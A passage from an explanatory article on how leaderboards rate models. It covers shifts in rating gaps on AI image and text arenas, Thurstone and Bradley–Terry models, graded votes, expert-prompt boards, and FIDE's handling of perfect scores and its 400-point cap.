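HiDream's model was level with GPT Image 1.5 in June but 85 points behind three months later. GPT Image 2 gained fewer than 4,000 comparisons in that time, so ordinary new votes are unlikely to have caused shifts this large. Artificial Analysis almost certainly changed which votes count or how much weight they get. These shifts are smaller than GPT-Image-2's drop on Arena, but they show that the gap between two models can change by 70 or 80 points after a board changes its method.

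One of Artificial Analysis's current rules probably widens rating gaps by itself. Each month, the company flags for retirement the prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. Retiring them makes the remaining votes more informative, but it also removes cases where the lower-rated model did just as well. Arena's users can keep submitting such prompts, although Arena has filtered out some low-quality prompts since February 2026.

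Artificial Analysis replaced both its voters and its prompts, so its data can't separate their effects any better than Arena's can. A useful experiment would change only one of them, for example by having the screened evaluators judge images made from Arena's prompts.

### The image board in late November

GPT-Image-2 stayed well ahead of other companies' models through the summer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that MAI-Image-2.6 entered Arena's leaderboard in August in second place, 79 points above its predecessor. OpenAI's next generation, GPT-Image-2.5, overtook GPT-Image-2 in the autumn. At the end of October, OpenAI models held the first three places on Arena, with GPT-Image-2 third.

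By mid-November, GPT-Image-2 was fifth on Arena's overall board at 1,382, behind models at 1,410, 1,400 and 1,387 and a leader at 1,428 ± 5. The leader would be expected to beat it 57% of the time. On the Art board that Arena published on 29 November, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led the runner-up by four points, which makes them almost evenly matched. GPT-Image-2 was also fifth on that board, 47 points behind the leader.

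None of these models has come near GPT-Image-2's April score of 1,512. If Arena had left that score unchanged, it would still be 84 points above the mid-November leader's, and the image models released in those seven months would appear worse than GPT-Image-2.

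## What a large gap means and other ways to report dominance

Even a precisely measured rating gap doesn't necessarily show how much more people like one model than another. Suppose model A leads B by 800 points and C leads D by 150. Psychologists have had an argument since the 1920s for concluding that people like A much more than B, and C only a little more than D. That argument holds only if votes disagree for one particular reason.

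### From frequent choice to strong preference

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people choose by comparing impressions, and that impressions vary from one occasion to the next. An answer of quality θ gives a voter an impression of θ plus random noise, and the voter picks the answer that makes the better impression. The noise often leads the voter to pick the worse answer when the two are close in quality, but rarely when one is much better. A higher win rate therefore implies a larger difference in quality.

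With normally distributed noise, the formula is

P(A beats B) = Φ((θA − θB)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the spread of the noise in the comparison. Glickman treats this and the Bradley–Terry formula as two versions of one model, which differ only in the curve that turns a difference in strength into a win rate.

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Each option then has a value v, and people choose A over B with probability vA/(vA + vB), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with v = e^θ. People choose options with higher v more often, but Luce's assumption doesn't imply that they feel more strongly about them.

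Thurstone's version does make that connection, but the win rate depends only on the ratio of the difference to the noise, σ. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit. If σ is 1, A wins 84% of votes and leads by 290 Elo points. If σ is 1/2, the lead is 653 points, and if σ is 1/3, it is 1,148. A is equally good in all three cases, and the lead grows only because the voters are more consistent.

George Fullerton and James McKeen Cattell stated the related principle in 1892 that differences people notice equally often are equal. Later versions add an exception for differences that people always or never notice, and a model that wins every vote falls under that exception.

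### Two cases that test the argument

Suppose B gives the same answers as A but with one spelling mistake in each. Every voter slightly prefers A, so A wins 100% of the votes and the gap is infinite, although few people would pay much to switch from B to A.

Now suppose the two models write in different styles, and 70% of voters strongly prefer A while 30% mildly prefer B. A leads by 147 points. The lead would be the same if A's supporters cared twice as much, or if they preferred A only mildly and B's supporters felt strongly.

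A defender of Thurstone's argument has a good reply to both cases. In the first, "slightly" comes from some other scale, such as what people would pay. On Thurstone's scale, a difference that no voter gets wrong is large, however little it matters. The second case breaks his assumptions because the 30% want something different from the other voters rather than misjudging the answers, so no single difference in quality describes both groups.

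The reply is correct, but it means a large gap shows only that the difference between two models is easy to detect. That difference could still be trivial, and most readers of a leaderboard want to know how big it is.

For a larger gap to mean a stronger preference, three things would have to hold:

- Votes disagree because the same person would judge the same answers differently on another day, and not because people or prompts differ.
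- The noise is equally large for every pair of models.
- Voters sometimes pick the worse answer even when the difference is large, since otherwise the gap has no upper limit.

A leaderboard could test the first condition by showing voters the same two answers again a few weeks later. If noise alone explained a 70% win rate, the second vote would match the first 58% of the time, whereas if stable tastes explained it, the two votes would always match. Arena's users write their own prompts and get new answers each time, so few of its votes repeat an earlier comparison.

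The condition is unlikely to hold there anyway, because prompts vary so much. The gap mainly measures how consistent a model's advantage is across prompts and voters. A model that is a little better on 99% of prompts leads by 798 points, while one that is much better on 70% and a little worse on the rest leads by 147.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example that poses the same problem for any single scale. A child can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. The child always prefers a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one, but still can't decide between the pony and the bicycle with the bell. To fit these choices, the Bradley–Terry ratings of the two bicycles would have to be infinitely far apart, yet both equal to the pony's. An AI model that repeats its predecessor's answers with small faults removed could produce the same pattern.

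### Reporting the record itself

The most cautious way to report an unbeaten model is to give a lower bound with no upper one, such as "at least 607 points" for 100 straight wins. However, this bound depends on the number of votes as well as on the model's strength. An equally strong model with 1,000 straight wins gets a bound of 1,009, so a table sorted by lower bounds would favour whichever models the site showed most often.

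Printing the counts, such as "99 wins, no ties and 1 loss against B", avoids this. Readers can see how little data the rating is based on, and they can treat ties however they like. But a board of 427 models has 90,951 pairs, which is too many to read, and many pairs have few votes or none.

Some tables of head-to-head win rates are calculated from fitted ratings rather than from counts of wins. *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (Ustalov, 2024) describes a toolkit that does this using Luce's formula. For a 100–0 record and a ridge penalty of λ = 1/2, such a table would show 98%. It would also show a win rate for two models that had never been compared. A leaderboard that publishes these tables should mark which numbers are predictions.

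**An average win rate over a fixed roster** is easier to read. The operator picks, say, 20 opponents, collects the same number of votes against each, and averages the results. An unbeaten model scores 100%, and the choice of solver or penalty doesn't affect the figure. Because the roster is fixed, listing eight more copies of a model doesn't change anyone's score.

However, the average compresses differences at the top of the scale. A model that loses one vote in 100 and a model that loses one in 1,000 are about 400 Elo points apart against the same opponent, but their averages differ by less than one percentage point. The average also doesn't show which opponents the model lost to. Winning 99% of the time against each of ten opponents gives the same average as beating nine of them every time and the tenth 90% of the time. As models improve, they all start to beat the old opponents, so the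 operator has to choose new ones, which makes new scores incomparable with old ones.

**A Copeland score**, which comes from voting theory, is the number of opponents a model beats in a majority of their votes minus the number it loses to. It ignores the size of each win rate. In the three-player game from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 beats both opponents and so has the top Copeland score, although the Elo fit puts player 2 first.

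This method needs relatively few votes when a model is dominant. Fourteen straight wins against each of the other 426 models on Arena's text board, about 6,000 votes in total, would establish with 95% confidence that a model beats every one of them. Some of Arena's leading models already have that many votes, though not spread so evenly across opponents. A closely matched pair needs many more votes, about 380 to show that a 55% win rate is above one half.

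A Copeland score ignores the size of a model's lead, so a model that wins 51% of the time against every other model gets the same score as one that wins 99%. This may be acceptable for a dominant model, whose first place is certain but whose lead is hard to estimate from the votes.

### Asking how much better

To measure strength of preference, a leaderboard can ask voters for it, for example by offering "much better" and "slightly better" for each side. The simplest way to use these votes is to assign numbers, such as 2 for "much" and 1 for "slightly", and average them. A then averages 1.0 in the spelling-mistake case and 1.1 in the case of the two styles. Nobody can say whether "much" should count for 2 or 1.5, but using 1.5 lowers the second average to 0.75 and reverses the order.

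An ordered version of the Bradley–Terry formula estimates this from the votes. It assumes that people press "much better" when the difference they feel passes some threshold, and it sets the threshold by how often they press it. Suppose they do so in half of all votes between evenly matched models. That puts the threshold at ln 3, or 191 points, and the two cases come out like this:

| | Everyone slightly prefers A | 70% strongly prefer A, 30% mildly prefer B |
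|---|---|---|
| A's recorded win rate | 100% | 70% |
| Gap from plain votes | infinite | 147 |
| Gap from graded votes | 95 | 305 |
| Win rate that the graded fit predicts | 63% | 85% |

Graded votes give the second case the larger gap, which matches what most people would mean by a stronger preference. But the graded fit predicts that A will lose 37 votes in 100 in the first case, when it lost none, and only 15 in the second, when it lost 30. These predictions are wrong because the fit still assumes equal noise everywhere. A board that collects graded votes should therefore publish separate figures for how often a model wins and how much better its answers seem.

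Graded votes can also give an unbeaten model a finite rating. If A wins all 100 votes, 90 of them by "much better", the same fit puts it 579 points ahead. If all 100 are "much better", the gap is infinite again. Voters may disagree about what "much better" means, which matters most if a model attracts an unusual group of users.

### Harder prompts

Leaderboards can also address lopsided or uninformative votes by changing which prompts count. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes a leaderboard, launched in November 2025, that counts only votes on expert-level prompts. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, classifies each prompt, without the answers, by whether it shows the kind of reasoning an expert would use. About 5.5% of prompts pass, compared with about a third for the site's older Hard category, which requires six of seven qualities such as specificity and technical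 accuracy.

Ratings are more spread out on expert prompts. To rule out an effect of sample size, LMArena drew 20 random samples from all prompts and 20 from the hard ones, each with as many votes as the expert set. The top 30 models spanned an average of 56 points in the samples from all prompts and 66 in the hard-prompt samples, compared with 84 in the expert set.

Individual pairs can change far more. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind xAI's Grok 4.1 on general prompts, an expected win rate of 49%, and 105 points ahead on expert prompts, an expected win rate of 65%. LMArena describes this as an "expert advantage" of +85 for Opus and −25 for Grok. Each board has its own arbitrary reference point, so only the 110-point difference between those two figures is meaningful.

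Expert ratings are less precise because only 5.5% of votes come from prompts that qualify. Margins of error are about 4.3 times as wide as on the full leaderboard, while the spread of the top 30 is only 1.5 times as wide. On the first expert board, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 1,501 ± 26 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed with 1,484 ± 17, so their order was uncertain. But because of the wider spread, separating two models should take fewer than half as many expert votes as ordinary ones, if the operator can get people to ask expert questions.

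Harder prompts may make a dominant model's lead even more difficult to measure. If they stretch a 400-point lead by the same factor of 1.5, the leader's win rate rises from 91% to 97%, and losses become even rarer. Harder prompts help when ties and near-random choices on easy prompts have masked the leader's advantage, but they don't help measure a gap that is already very wide.

The choice of prompts can also change which model leads. When LMArena refitted its ratings to weight the eight largest occupational fields equally, including law and medicine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leader on expert prompts, came fifth. A large lead on one mix of prompts may not carry over to another.

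Leaderboards that don't rely on votes can have a similar shortage of failures. Arena's board for AI agents scores how models handle command-line errors. According to Arena's changelog, the score at first covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model got no credit for avoiding errors entirely. In October 2026, Arena switched to counting failures per command, which gives a model with no failures the best possible score.

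### How chess handles perfect scores

The rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), include a table for converting a percentage score into a rating difference. FIDE describes the difference for a 100% score as "necessarily indeterminate" but sets it at 800 points because it has to put a number on every result.

| Score | FIDE's table | Bradley–Terry formula |
|---|---|---|
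| 75% | 193 | 191 |
| 90% | 366 | 382 |
| 95% | 470 | 512 |
| 99% | 677 | 798 |
| 100% | 800 | infinite |

FIDE's table roughly follows Thurstone's normal curve. The two columns nearly agree up to 90%, but at 99% they are 121 points apart. Scores near the middle of the range can't show which curve is better, so part of any large gap comes from the choice of formula.

The 800-point convention lets people publish a performance rating for a perfect result. ChessBase's *7/7 points, rating performance 2955!* (2026) reports on a player who won all seven games at that year's Olympiad. If 2955 comes from FIDE's convention, the opponents' ratings averaged 2155. Winning 70 out of 70 games against the same opposition would also give 2955. By the exact method for lower bounds, seven straight wins show only that the player was at least 109 points stronger than opponents of that level.

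FIDE is more careful with newcomers. It adds two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents, which amounts to Glickman's phantom player with one win and one loss. A newcomer who wins five games against 1800-rated opponents then has a score of 6 out of 7, or 86%, and starts at 2109. The 800-point rule alone would give 2600. FIDE also caps first ratings at 2200.

FIDE uses online Elo for established players, with a step size of K = 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. For a long time, it treated any rating difference above 400 as exactly 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeded 92% and each win earned at least 0.8 points.

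In 2025 this rule drew attention to Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that he won all 11 games against opponents rated 2250 or lower and gained nine points. From 1 October that year FIDE dropped the cap for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people by its count. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said this meant "No more farming", and FIDE argued that the change would make top ratings fairer and more accurate.

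FIDE had changed the rule before, according to Chess.com's *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes...* The cap applied to every game until the end of 2021, to only one game per tournament until February 2024, and then to every game again. For rapid and blitz chess, FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024) instead excludes from ratings any game between players 600 or more points apart if either is above 2600.

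*Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas that allow both versions to be compared with actual results. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. That is 96.5%, with a margin of error from roughly 93% to 99%. The capped rule gives an expected score of 92%, which is too low. FIDE's table without a cap gives 98% to 100% at these rating differences, and exactly 100% above 735 points, which is too high for most such games.

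The cap has a large effect on ratings. Sonas considers a strong grandmaster who scores 12.5 points in 13 games of this kind, a typical result. The grandmaster gains about 5 rating points with the cap and loses about 5 without it. The current wording applies the cap to a player rated 2649 but not to one rated 2650. Sonas thinks a cap of 500 or 600 points, which would put the expected score at 96% or 98%, might have matched reality better.

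The cap encourages strong players to enter open tournaments, because a win always adds points. But once the difference passes 400 points, the calculation ignores how much weaker the opponent is. Online Elo normally gives an unbeaten player less for each win as the rating gap grows. With the cap, each win over a much weaker player adds the same 0.8 points, so 1,000 of them add 800, and anyone who scores above 92% in such games can keep gaining points. The rating then partly measures how many easy games a player has entered.

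Without the cap, the rounding in FIDE's table causes the opposite distortion. When the favourite plays an opponent rated more than 735 points lower, a win adds nothing to the favourite's rating, a draw lowers it by 5 points and a loss lowers it by 10.

AI leaderboards could adopt the cap for display only. A table might show "400+" for any gap above 400 points, with the wins, losses and ties beside it, while the fit still uses the uncapped ratings.

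### Checks for analysts

The first step is to test for separation, using Butler and Whelan's path test to check whether the votes give the leader a finite lead. If they do, the next step is to count the losses and ties that connect the leader to the other models, and the users who cast those votes.

Each category needs its own test. If losses were spread evenly, a model with 20 losses on the whole board would have about one on expert prompts, and a one-in-three chance of having none.

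The next step is to refit the ratings under several penalties. Ridge strengths of 1/2, 0.01 and 0.001 on the summed scale cover most of the range in current use. The choice barely changes a lead based on 9,900 wins and 100 losses, but it moves a lead based on a 100–0 record by more than 900 points. If the results differ by more than the printed margin of error, the leaderboard should publish the range.

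These refits take little computing time. Ustalov's toolkit, Evalica, fits Bradley–Terry ratings to 1.7 million votes in about 1.2 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 52 seconds for Chatbot Arena's code. It also calculates average win rates, online Elo and several other scores from the same votes. Agreement among these methods supports the order of the models but not the size of a lead, since most of the scores are on different scales.

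**The last check compares direct gaps with chained ones.** The analyst picks an opponent with many direct votes against the leader and calculates the gap from those votes alone. The analyst then removes those votes and refits the board on the rest to get the chained gap. This follows Glickman's advice that the votes held back for a test should match the prediction one wants to make. If the Bradley–Terry formula is right, the two gaps should agree within their margins of error.

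In the earlier three-model example, A beats C less often than the chain through B predicts. With 1,000 votes per pair, the direct gap between A and C is 241 ± 27 points and the chained gap is 382 ± 35. The difference of 141 points has a margin of 44, so the misfit is obvious. With 100 votes per pair, the margin would be 140, and the misfit would be barely detectable.

An unbeaten model has no direct gap to compare, but the analyst can calculate how probable its record would be at the win rate the chain predicts. If the chain predicts 90% and the direct record is 100–0, the probability is about one in 38,000. If the chain predicts 99.9% and the record is 98–2, the probability of at least two losses is about 0.5%. Repeating the calculation at both ends of the chained gap's margin of error accounts for the uncertainty in the chain.

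Careless votes and ties make the direct gap smaller than the chained one. A direct gap much larger than the chained one suggests that one model is a slightly improved copy of the other, as with Savage's two bicycles. The improved model wins nearly every direct comparison with the old version but does about as well as the old version against everyone else.
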